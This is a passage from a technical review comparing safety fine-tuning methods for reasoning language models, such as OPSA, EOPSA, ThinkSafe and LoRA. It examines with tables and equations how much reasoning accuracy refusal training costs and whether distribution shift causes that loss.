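If $q$ is a prompt, $c_q$ the instruction that goes with it, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $p_0$ the frozen copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\Big(p_0(\cdot\mid c_q,q,y_{<t}),\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\Big)$$

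Here $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Fu and colleagues' main equation uses $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$, but in the experiments $D$ is the average of the KL divergences in both directions.

$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$ is large when the model gives little probability to tokens that the copy finds likely, and $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$ is large when the reverse is true. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a similar method with a written safety policy as the instruction. It uses only the second measure, on the grounds that safety training needs to prevent bad responses more than to reproduce every good one. In Fu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-0.6B, the choice barely affected overall safety, with all three options scoring between 88.2 and 88.8 out of 100.

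A small example shows how this loss differs from the SFT loss. Suppose the model gives "Here" a probability of 0.9 and "I" a probability of 0.1 at one position, while the copy gives the reverse. The divergence is 1.76 nats in either direction. With $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$, the gradient on a token's logit is its probability under the model minus its probability under the copy, which is 0.8 for "Here" and −0.8 for "I". The gradient is zero where the two distributions match, whereas every SFT example pushes the model towards the one token it contains at each position, even when the model wrote the text.

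### The first ten tokens

Fu and colleagues argue that SFT wastes effort by training on the whole response, because a few early tokens largely determine whether a model complies. To test this, they took 500 responses by the untrained Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts and measured how far its probabilities at each token were from those of the copy with the refusal instruction. The divergence peaked in the first ten tokens and had declined by about the thirtieth. It was also high on words that often begin a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and on formatting marks, such as those for bold text.

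Throughout the response, the model remained further from the copy after ThinkSafe training than after OPSA training. But OPSA trains a model to match this copy, while ThinkSafe uses a different instruction, so OPSA would score better on this measure even if both methods taught refusal equally well. The analysis also covers only harmful prompts. Fu and colleagues suggest that SFT disturbs reasoning by training on the rest of the response, but they did not measure token by token how either method changed the model's answers to mathematics problems.

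### Choosing the instruction

The frozen copy can teach only what its instruction brings out. If it complies despite an instruction to refuse, training moves the model towards compliance. Fu and colleagues therefore compare instructions by their teacher flip rate, where the teacher is the frozen copy:

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{\text{harmful prompts with an unsafe response without } c \text{ and a safe one with } c}{\text{all harmful prompts}}$$

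The flip rate can be measured without any training. For example, if a model responds unsafely to 80 of 100 harmful prompts and an instruction makes 60 of those responses safe, the flip rate is 60%.

GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions that varied in length, strictness and style. Fu and colleagues chose one that describes refusing as the model's "only allowed action" and rules out safer versions, academic discussion and partial help. They also trained three small models with a weak instruction, a medium one and this strongest one, using 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless prompts. Each cell below gives the flip rate, then the safety score after training (out of 100, higher is safer).

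| Instruction | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11.0 / 64.2 | 19.0 / 78.6 | 9.0 / 61.0 |
| Medium | 71.3 / 81.9 | 58.0 / 87.3 | 35.0 / 70.5 |
| Strongest | 77.5 / 84.4 | 66.3 / 88.4 | 54.3 / 73.0 |

Safety rose with the flip rate in all three models. Three instructions are too few to show how closely the two are related, but the gap between the weak instruction and the others is large. Fu and colleagues measured the flip rates on HarmBench, which is also one of their safety tests, so the choice of instruction may slightly favour OPSA on that test, though not on the reasoning tests.

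### How much did OPSA help?

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained five models on SafeChain's 40,000 prompts, with OPSA and with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe. Both methods updated all of each model's weights. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA and two sets of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five rates, three for harmful responses and two for over-refusal.

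| Model | Reasoning before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Safety before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 59.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| R1-1.5B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| R1-8B | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 67.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 |

OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on both measures for every model, by an average of 3.04 points in reasoning and 4.00 in safety.

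The ThinkSafe results also cover training that updates all of a model's weights on self-generated data, which Lee and colleagues did not test. The models lost 3.5 points of reasoning accuracy on average, compared with 4.5 when they trained on SafeChain's external responses. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 75.7% to 62.3% on MATH-500, whereas it lost about one point in Lee and colleagues' tests with LoRA. Self-generated data alone therefore doesn't protect a model's reasoning.

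OPSA's average loss was only 0.4 points, but the individual tests give a less favourable picture.

| Test | OPSA compared with ThinkSafe | OPSA compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +8.66 | +3.4 |
| GPQA | +4.46 | −0.2 |
| MATH-500 | +1.51 | −3.7 |
| GSM8K | +0.89 | −2.4 |
| MBPP | −0.37 | +0.7 |

More than half of OPSA's reasoning advantage over ThinkSafe comes from HumanEval. If OPSA had preserved programming ability better, it should also have scored higher on MBPP, but the two methods were about equal there. HumanEval scores can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 82.9% to 92.7% after training on SafeChain, which is unlikely to have made the model much better at programming. The score may have risen because training made the model finish more of its programs within the test's limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

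In mathematics, OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe was only about a point, and all five models scored lower on both GSM8K and MATH-500 after OPSA than before safety training. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, lost the most, with drops of 3.7 points overall and 11.6 on MATH-500. Training on current outputs reduced the safety tax in these tests but did not remove it.

### Sampling, loss or instruction?

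Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the model's current outputs. ThinkSafe and OPSA used the same prompts, but they differed in other ways besides when the model wrote its responses.

| | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the responses | The original model, once | The current model, throughout training |
| Target at each position | The one token in the response | The frozen copy's probabilities for all tokens |
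| Instruction for harmful prompts | Two sentences | A stricter text, selected from 30 |
| Instruction for harmless prompts | None | Answer helpfully and don't refuse |
| Safety filter on responses | Llama-Guard | None |

Any of these differences could affect reasoning. For example, matching the copy's full probabilities gives a less noisy signal than copying single tokens, and a developer could also match them on a fixed dataset. To isolate the effect of training on current outputs, researchers would need to keep OPSA's loss and instructions and change only the source of the responses. Fu and colleagues don't report such a test.

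The amount of training may also have differed. For each method, Fu and colleagues measured reasoning at the epoch with the best safety score. With OPSA on Qwen3-0.6B, this was the first of three epochs. They do not give the epoch for ThinkSafe. If it was later, the extra training could explain part of the loss in reasoning.

### What does training on current outputs cost?

Lee and colleagues ran their own comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, with two methods that train on the model's current outputs. One was on-policy self-distillation, using ThinkSafe's short refusal instruction for harmful prompts and no instruction for harmless ones. The other was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward came from a safety classifier and a format check.

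One tested variant of ThinkSafe replaces the SFT loss on harmless prompts with $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$ at each token of the responses that the original model wrote. This loss starts at zero and rises only if the model drifts from its original behaviour.

| Method | Hours | Safety average (lower is safer) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.65 | 43.97 |
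| ThinkSafe with KL on harmless prompts | 3.45 | 26.4 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.7 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9 | 45.7 |

GRPO took seven times as long as ThinkSafe, and self-distillation took twelve times as long. Producing new responses throughout training is slow because models generate one token at a time, while SFT can process a finished text all at once. ThinkSafe needed only 0.45 hours to generate its data. *Retaining by Doing* suggests that generating the data again for each epoch could be enough. By these figures, doing so for ThinkSafe's three epochs would bring its total time to about four hours.

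On-policy self-distillation kept 1.7 points more reasoning accuracy than ThinkSafe. The variant with the KL term recovered 1.5 of those points without any new responses. This suggests that the form of the loss matters at least as much as training on current outputs, and that a developer could get most of the benefit from a fixed set of responses. However, this is one comparison on a very small model, and the differences are small.

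### Training on fewer tokens

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, found two faults in methods that score every token of a response.

The frozen copy becomes a poor training target once a response has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues cut off the untrained model's responses to harmful prompts after various numbers of tokens and had the copy, with its refusal instruction, finish them. The longer the unsafe beginning, the less often the result was safe. After hundreds of tokens of planning how to read the diary, even a copy told to refuse tends to continue the plan, so training a model to match it at that point teaches the model to continue too. This limits the advantage of correcting a model's current mistakes.

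The other fault is that much of the difference between the model and the copy concerns style. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence. Liu and colleagues classed 71% of those tokens as irrelevant to safety, such as places where the copy was more likely to write "handle" than "approach". When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on one type of token at a time, the irrelevant types still raised the share of safe responses from 54.4% to between 76% and 79%. The safety-related types raised that share to between 78% and 89% with fewer tokens, and preserved slightly more reasoning accuracy.

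EOPSA addresses the unreliable guidance by limiting response length. Every 50 steps, it tests limits of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and picks the longest at which the copy still reaches a safe result at least 75% of the time. Training started at 128 tokens and moved to 1,024 after 50 steps, by which time the beginnings of the model's own responses had become safer.

To remove differences of style, EOPSA compares the model's most likely next token with the copy's. It keeps only the positions where the copy changes direction ("But" where the model would write "The"), where the copy turns from doing the task to examining it ("check" instead of "make"), or where either token is a word about risk or refusal. GPT-4o compiled the word lists before training. On Qwen3-1.7B, this left about 7 tokens per response, compared with 654 for self-distillation on every token.

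The table gives reasoning accuracy, then the share of safe responses to harmful prompts. The reasoning tests were MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems).

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8 / 54.4 | 74.7 / 71.4 | 66.7 / 45.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 60.3 / 79.5 | 74.1 / 93.0 | 64.8 / 70.4 |
| GRPO | 60.0 / 83.7 | 71.9 / 95.1 | 65.7 / 85.4 |
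| Self-distillation on every token | 60.5 / 83.5 | 73.9 / 94.2 | 66.1 / 75.6 |
| OPSA | 59.9 / 88.7 | 73.6 / 96.7 | 65.7 / 93.4 |
| EOPSA | 61.7 / 91.2 | 74.3 / 98.1 | 66.7 / 96.1 |

EOPSA had the best reasoning and safety scores on all three models and lost at most 1.1 points of reasoning accuracy. It lost 0.5 points on Qwen3-14B and 0.3 on Qwen3-32B, while the share of safe responses rose above 99% on both. Its reasoning accuracy was 0.7 to 1.8 points higher than OPSA's. Liu and colleagues tested each model three times, which measures variation between tests but not between training runs.

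Liu and colleagues did not reproduce OPSA's reasoning advantage over ThinkSafe. Both methods averaged 66.4% across the three models. On Qwen3-1.7B, where Fu and colleagues had measured a 4.2-point advantage for OPSA, OPSA scored slightly lower than ThinkSafe. Liu and colleagues used each method's official settings, which for ThinkSafe presumably means LoRA. If so, training with LoRA on a fixed dataset preserved reasoning as well as training all the weights on the model's current outputs, though the ThinkSafe models were less safe.

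Tests of EOPSA's two parts on Qwen3-1.7B suggest that the gain in reasoning comes from ignoring differences of style. The length limit alone raised safety from 83.5% to 86.1% but left reasoning at 60.5%. The token filter alone raised safety to 89.2% and reasoning to 61.2%. Training on a random 2% of tokens gave a safety score of 80.4%, compared with 90.0% for a similar number of selected tokens, so the choice of tokens matters as well as their number. EOPSA also took 49% less time to generate responses and 28% less time to train than self-distillation on every token of the same data.

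All of these self-distillation methods keep the copy frozen. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the copy with the current model every 100 steps, which meant once in a 200-step run. Without the length limit or the token filter, this replacement raised safety from 83.5% to 91.6% but lowered reasoning from 60.5% to 55.4%, with losses on all four tests. The model trained on its current outputs in both runs, so doing that alone did not prevent the loss. A copy with the original weights pulls the model back when its reasoning drifts, but the replacement had already drifted.

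## Does a larger shift bring a larger loss of reasoning?

If unfamiliar training text harms reasoning by changing the model, models that change more should lose more accuracy. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in two experiments on s1.1-7B, and studies of other kinds of fine-tuning have found it too. But most of these studies measured how far a model's outputs had drifted after training, and drift grows with the amount of training as well as with the mismatch in the data. A few experiments varied how well the data matched the model while keeping most other things the same. They support a causal link, but none involved safety training.

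### Two experiments with DirectRefusal

Xie and colleagues first trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 or 600 of the original DirectRefusal examples. They then fixed the total at 600 examples and varied the share that the model had rewritten, from none to all. After each run, they measured the model's accuracy and compared its answers on MATH-500 with those it gave before safety training.

| Experiment | Training data | Accuracy (%) |
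|---|---|---|
| More original examples | 100 original | 56.6 |
| More original examples | 600 original | 16.4 |
| More rewriting | 600 original | 29.0 |
| More rewriting | 600 rewritten | 66.4 |

The paper does not name the test behind these figures, but it was probably MATH-500. All four figures are multiples of 0.2, as scores on a 500-question test would be, and the highest exceeds the untrained model's average over the four reasoning tests (57.8%). The untrained model scored 81.4% on MATH-500. If that was the test, training on 100 short refusals lowered its score by about 25 points, and training on 600 lowered it by 65.

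Both experiments include a run trained on 600 original examples, but the two runs' scores differ by 12.6 points, and the paper doesn't explain why. If both scores come from 500 questions, the gap is about five standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. The runs may have used different samples from DirectRefusal's 1,000 examples, or used the examples in a different order. The gap implies a standard deviation of about 9 points for a single run's score, though two runs give only a very rough estimate.

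The overall changes of 40 and 37 points are too large to dismiss as noise of this size, but smaller differences are less certain. For example, rewriting STAR-1 raised the MATH-500 score by 10 points, which is less than the gap between these two supposedly identical conditions.

### How similar were the answers?

Xie and colleagues used four scores to compare the answers before and after training. A higher score means more similar answers.

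| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Sequences of one to four words that appear in both texts |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without other words in between |
| Embedding similarity | Two lists of numbers, each representing the meaning of a whole text |
| BERTScore | The meaning of individual tokens in context, with each token matched to the closest one in the other text |

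The scores fell as the number of original examples grew. BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and embedding similarity rose as the share of rewritten examples grew. Average embedding similarity reached 0.802 when the model had rewritten all 600 examples. Xie and colleagues don't list BERTScore among the scores that rose.

Xie and colleagues also compared models trained on the original and rewritten versions of all three safety datasets. Models trained on the rewrites generally gave answers closer to the untrained model's. The paper does not discuss whether similarity improved least for STAR-1, where rewriting recovered the smallest share of the lost accuracy, though this would be a useful check.

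None of the four scores measures whether an answer is correct. Suppose the untrained model wrote "The total is 12 apples". ROUGE-L gives 0.80 to the wrong answer "The total is 13 apples" and only 0.36 to the correct answer "There are 12 apples in total". So similarity and accuracy could change independently.

However, some failures, such as refusing to answer a mathematics problem, would lower both accuracy and word overlap with the model's earlier answers. Xie and colleagues found that on XSTest the trained models relied heavily on phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question", and they attribute the low word overlap on MATH-500 to this. If they are right, part of the measured drift consists of refusals, and that part's correlation with accuracy is weak evidence about the model's ability to reason.

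### More mismatch or more training?

The experiment with 100 to 600 original DirectRefusal examples varied the amount of training, while each example stayed about as unlike the model's own writing. Six times as many examples mean six times as many updates if the batch size and number of epochs stay the same. The experiment shows that more training on these refusals does more damage, but more training on the model's own refusals might also do more damage.

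The rewriting experiment is more informative because it kept the number of examples fixed, but rewriting changes more than how familiar the text is to the model. It also adds variety to traces that were identical, and it can change the length and content of the answers. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the original answer refused to explain how to sell drugs online, and the rewrite added a list of legal products to sell instead. Any of these changes could have affected accuracy.

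Xie and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is a "primary driver" of the lost reasoning. Their results are consistent with this but show only that drift and lost accuracy occurred together.

### Drift on the new task

A less circular approach is to measure drift on one set of prompts and lost ability on another. Shenfeld and colleagues did this in *RL's Razor*. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the trained one and $\tau$ the new task, their measure of drift is

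$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

This is the average KL divergence on prompts from the task the model has just learned. It doesn't use any of the tests that measure forgetting.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with SFT or GRPO. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions for SFT, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. In a fourth experiment, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

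For each method, they trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar performance only by losing earlier abilities, and the loss was greatest after training on mathematics. A quadratic curve relating drift to forgetting explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$).

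Benchmark scores can fall for superficial reasons, such as a changed answer format. To check for deeper changes, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where values near 1 mean little change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although the models did about equally well on the new task. SFT had therefore changed how the model represented text unrelated to its training.

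### A controlled test with handwritten digits

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a task small enough to control the mismatch directly. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. When shown a digit, the network had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it did on clothing.

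Because each image has five correct answers, the researchers could vary the labels while keeping them all correct. In one set, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, they randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. For the set they call the oracle, they sampled from the correct digits in proportion to the network's own probabilities, which gives the closest possible match to the network among fully correct labels.

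The size of the mismatch can be estimated as the KL divergence of the labels from the network's predictions. In the network's first round of training, the label for each digit image was chosen at random from the five correct digits. If the network learned this perfectly, it gives each of them a probability of 0.2. The divergence is then $\log 5 = 1.61$ nats for the single label, $\log 2.5 = 0.92$ nats for the random choice between two, and zero for the oracle.

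Training on the oracle labels preserved more of the network's knowledge of clothing than any other method, including reinforcement learning. In a plot of forgetting against drift, the results for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation. The two sets of arbitrary labels also gave the same curve. SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning preserved as much knowledge as reinforcement learning did, so the labels mattered more than the training algorithm.

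Other measures predicted forgetting less well. Reverse KL divergence accounted for 93% of the variation, measures of weight change for 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's activations for 52% to 55%.

This is good causal evidence because the images and the accuracy of the labels stayed the same while the labels' match to the network changed. The oracle labels correspond to a language model's own responses after a safety filter. But the network chose among ten answers, whereas a safety example can contain hundreds of tokens and has to teach a behaviour the model rarely shows.

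### A weaker correlation in language models

*Retaining by Doing* tested the same relationship and found a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and forgetting, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

The study trained two small models on three new tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). It compared SFT on the model's own correct responses, SFT on correct responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and GRPO. It measured forgetting on the other two tasks, plus a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. Each cell below gives the KL divergence on the new task, then the average drop in score on the other tests, in percentage points.

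| Model and new task | SFT, own data | SFT, external data | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
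| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had by far the lowest drift in every row and almost no forgetting, as *RL's Razor* would predict. Drift was much less useful for predicting which of the two kinds of SFT would cause more forgetting. Training on the model's own data caused less drift than training on external data in five of the six rows, but less forgetting in only three. In four rows, the SFT model that drifted further forgot less. The SFT comparison is more relevant to a developer choosing between self-generated and external safety data, because that is also a choice between two kinds of SFT.

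### Why do the two studies differ?

Some of the difference comes from combining tasks. Drift on Countdown was often more than ten times as large as drift on the other tasks, but forgetting was not, so no single line can fit all 18 results. Within each task, the correlation calculated from the table is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for the other two. But each correlation is based on only six results and mainly reflects the gap between GRPO and SFT. *Retaining by Doing* also estimated drift from only 100 examples.

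The wide range of training settings in *RL's Razor* probably strengthened its correlation. A higher learning rate tends to increase both drift and forgetting, so some of the correlation reflects the amount of training, as in Xie and colleagues' first experiment. In *Retaining by Doing*, lowering the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting from SFT, but the models then learned the new task less well, even with ten epochs instead of two.

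How well each model learned the new task also matters, because learning less generally takes less change to the model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of on-policy self-distillation, assumes the link between drift and forgetting rather than demonstrating it, and only for models that are equally successful at the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the methods at similar levels of success, but the results in the table above are not matched this way.

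### Does the relationship apply to safety training?

The new task in safety training is mostly refusing harmful requests, so this measure of drift rises as refusal becomes more reliable, even if the model's mathematics is unaffected. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 70% of the time. Lowering this to 1% adds at least 2.6 nats to the KL divergence, and lowering it to 0.1% adds at least 4.2 nats. A fair comparison would therefore need models that are equally safe.

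*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting drift on a new task can prevent forgetting only when the new data is close enough to the old, and harmful requests are very different from mathematics problems. That paper and *TMS* (2026) also prove upper limits on how much the average score can change for a given drift on the old task itself. These limits, like a similar one in the ThinkSafe paper, guarantee little for answers with thousands of tokens.

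### Experiments that changed the training text

Studies that change the training data provide better evidence about cause than correlations between drift and forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for tokens in SFT data where the model confidently predicted a different one. Such tokens were common in the SFT data but not in text the model generated itself. Leaving them out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. The prompts and responses were otherwise the same, so this is direct evidence that conflict with the model's predictions causes forgetting. However, leaving tokens out also reduces the amount of training, and in safety data the excluded tokens would often include the start of a refusal.

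*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* compared training a model on its own reasoning with training it on GPT-4o's. Before training, GPT-4o's text had higher perplexity under the model. As the model trained on that text, sentences expressing its earlier knowledge became steadily less predictable to it. When it trained on its own reasoning, the same sentences stayed predictable or became more so. This links mismatch before training to later forgetting, but the two sources may also have differed in content and length.

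In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on responses that a model had written during a GRPO run improved performance on the new task slightly less than GRPO did and caused only slightly more forgetting. The paper also includes a simulation that uses simple bell curves to represent old knowledge and a new task. Even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting there when the new target was far from the starting point, so on-policy training did not remove the effect of a large shift.

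Mismatch may do harm only when training is strong enough to change the model a lot. This would explain why Qwen3-1.7B kept its reasoning accuracy after LoRA training on the unfamiliar text of STAR-1. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting depends on how developers optimise a model, even when the model has enough capacity and the training includes a penalty for changing its outputs on old data. Any test of mismatch therefore has to hold the training settings fixed.

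### How could researchers test for a causal effect?

A direct test would vary how probable the safety data is under the target model while keeping the data's length and content, the number of examples and the number of training steps the same. Researchers could choose 600 harmful prompts and have another model write twenty versions of a refusal to each, all with the same reasons and suggestions. Before training, they would measure how probable each version is under the target model, then put the most probable versions in one dataset and the least probable in another.

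If a user asks for help reading a flatmate's diary, a familiar refusal might be "I can't help you read her diary without her permission." An unfamiliar one might be "Perusing her diary sans permission is not something I'd facilitate." Both have ten words and the same message. In the full datasets, the researchers would match the number of tokens, because unusual words often take more than one. They would also match how varied the refusals are, because repetition alone makes text more predictable. The same model would write both datasets, to rule out differences between writers.

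The researchers would then train the target model on each dataset with the same settings and number of updates. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about a dozen runs per dataset if scores vary as much between runs as the two results for 600 original examples suggest. The researchers would count refusals and unfinished answers separately from wrong answers, and check that the models had become equally safe.

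If mismatch causes the loss, the models trained on unfamiliar refusals should lose more accuracy in mathematics. If both groups lose about the same amount, rewriting must help in some other way, such as by making the text more varied. Another model could then do the rewriting just as well.

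## What else could explain the loss of reasoning?

Safety training can lower a model's reasoning scores for reasons unrelated to who wrote the examples. The best-supported reason is the training method. Similar self-generated data lowered one small model's scores by about one point when training used LoRA and by nine when it updated all the weights. Refusals with no reasoning trace can also harm reasoning much more than refusals with a short trace, even when another model wrote that trace.

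The most serious objection to rewriting comes from research on mathematics, in which a model lost more than half of its AIME accuracy after training on correct solutions in its own words. The model was given a solution to each problem when it wrote its own, much as a model rewriting safety data is given the original refusal.

### Do short refusals teach a model to stop thinking?

Every DirectRefusal trace is a single sentence. A model trained only on such examples might learn to skip its reasoning on every prompt, including mathematics problems. This explanation overlaps with the mismatch hypothesis, because brevity is one way the data differs from the model's own writing. But it suggests a different remedy. Longer traces from any source should help, and rewriting a short trace should not help if it stays short.

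The losses that Xie and colleagues measured on s1.1-7B fit this explanation. They were smaller when the traces were longer, falling from 39 points with DirectRefusal to 37 with R1-ACT and 17 with STAR-1.

Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept them in the answers to harmless prompts. R1-8B then scored 64.1% on reasoning, compared with 67.57% when the refusals kept their traces. Its safety average also worsened, from 19.1% to 33.7% (lower is safer). The model had written all of the text itself, so another writer's style can't explain the loss. Without the traces, its own data did about as much damage as SafeChain and STAR-1. Qwen3-0.6B lost 2 points on reasoning in the same test, although it became slightly safer.

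Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may destabilise a model's reasoning, but they note that the test does not isolate this mechanism. Deleting the reasoning traces also increases the mismatch between the training data and the model's own outputs, because a model that normally writes a trace is very unlikely to respond without one.

A short reasoning trace may be enough to avoid most of the loss of reasoning ability. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 1,000 responses to harmful prompts and 100 to harmless ones, varying the source and length of the traces for the harmful prompts. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

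| Target model | Before training | Long traces by DeepSeek-R1 | Short traces by GPT-4o | Template traces by GPT-4o | Fixed refusal, empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 58.4 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| R1-8B | 47.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| R1-32B | 73.5 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 54.4 |

Training on GPT-4o's short traces lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on average, while training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces lowered it by 2.1. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that GPT-4o's text harms DeepSeek's distilled models more than their own teacher's text does. The short traces also improved safety, reducing the success rate of attacks on R1-32B from 52.0% to 1.3%.

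Training on refusals with an empty trace lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on average, but the losses were very uneven. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench but barely changed on the two mathematics tests. R1-32B kept its LiveCodeBench score but fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500, no better than its 52.5% on AIME, where the problems are much harder. The model had probably stopped thinking before it answered many of the easier problems, since general damage to its mathematical ability would not produce that pattern.

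Length does not explain why rewriting helped, though. The rewritten DirectRefusal trace that Xie and colleagues print is still one sentence, and their R1-ACT rewrite is a brief summary. Yet rewriting recovered more than half of the lost accuracy for both datasets.

### Could the tests be at fault?

Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning trace, but reasoning models often need more. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), R1-7B wrote an average of 13,054 tokens per attempt on 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only occasionally.

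The scores from before safety training suggest the tests underestimated s1.1-7B. It scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%. Reasoning training on about a thousand examples is unlikely to have erased half a model's knowledge. Many of the answers were probably unfinished or in a format the scoring program could not read.

But a token limit should favour a model that has learned to think less, because more of its answers will fit. The limit can therefore explain the losses from DirectRefusal only if training made the model's reasoning traces longer or more repetitive. It could also explain some of the benefit of rewriting if the concise rewrites taught the model to finish sooner. Rerunning the same trained models with a limit of 30,000 tokens would distinguish unfinished answers from wrong ones.

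A model can also score lower on reasoning tests because it refuses harmless questions. After training on the original datasets, s1.1-7B answered only about half of the harmless XSTest prompts with DirectRefusal or STAR-1, but 81% with R1-ACT. Yet R1-ACT reduced reasoning accuracy more than twice as much as STAR-1 did. If unnecessary refusals caused most of the loss, R1-ACT should have reduced accuracy the least.

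### How much depends on the training method?

LoRA limits how much training can change a model, because the change to each weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the change has at most $r$ independent directions. The number $r$ is called the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the scale of the change.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA with a rank of one was enough to make R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B safe with DirectRefusal. Reasoning declined only slightly, for example in programming for R1-14B and on AIME for R1-8B. Full training of R1-14B, by contrast, changed most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Adapting 16 of the model's middle layers also preserved reasoning better than adapting 16 early or late ones.

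The explanation that Xue and Mirzasoleiman propose does not depend on who wrote the refusals. They analyse a simple linear model that has learned an old task and then trains on a new one. The new task's inputs contain faint noise in the directions that the old task uses. This noise doesn't help to predict the new answers, so full training reduces the weights in those directions to zero and erases the old task. LoRA can change only a few directions. If the new task needs $r_{\text{new}}$ of them and the rank $r$ is at least that large, the loss on the old task satisfies

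$$L_{\text{old}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}} + \text{a small term}$$

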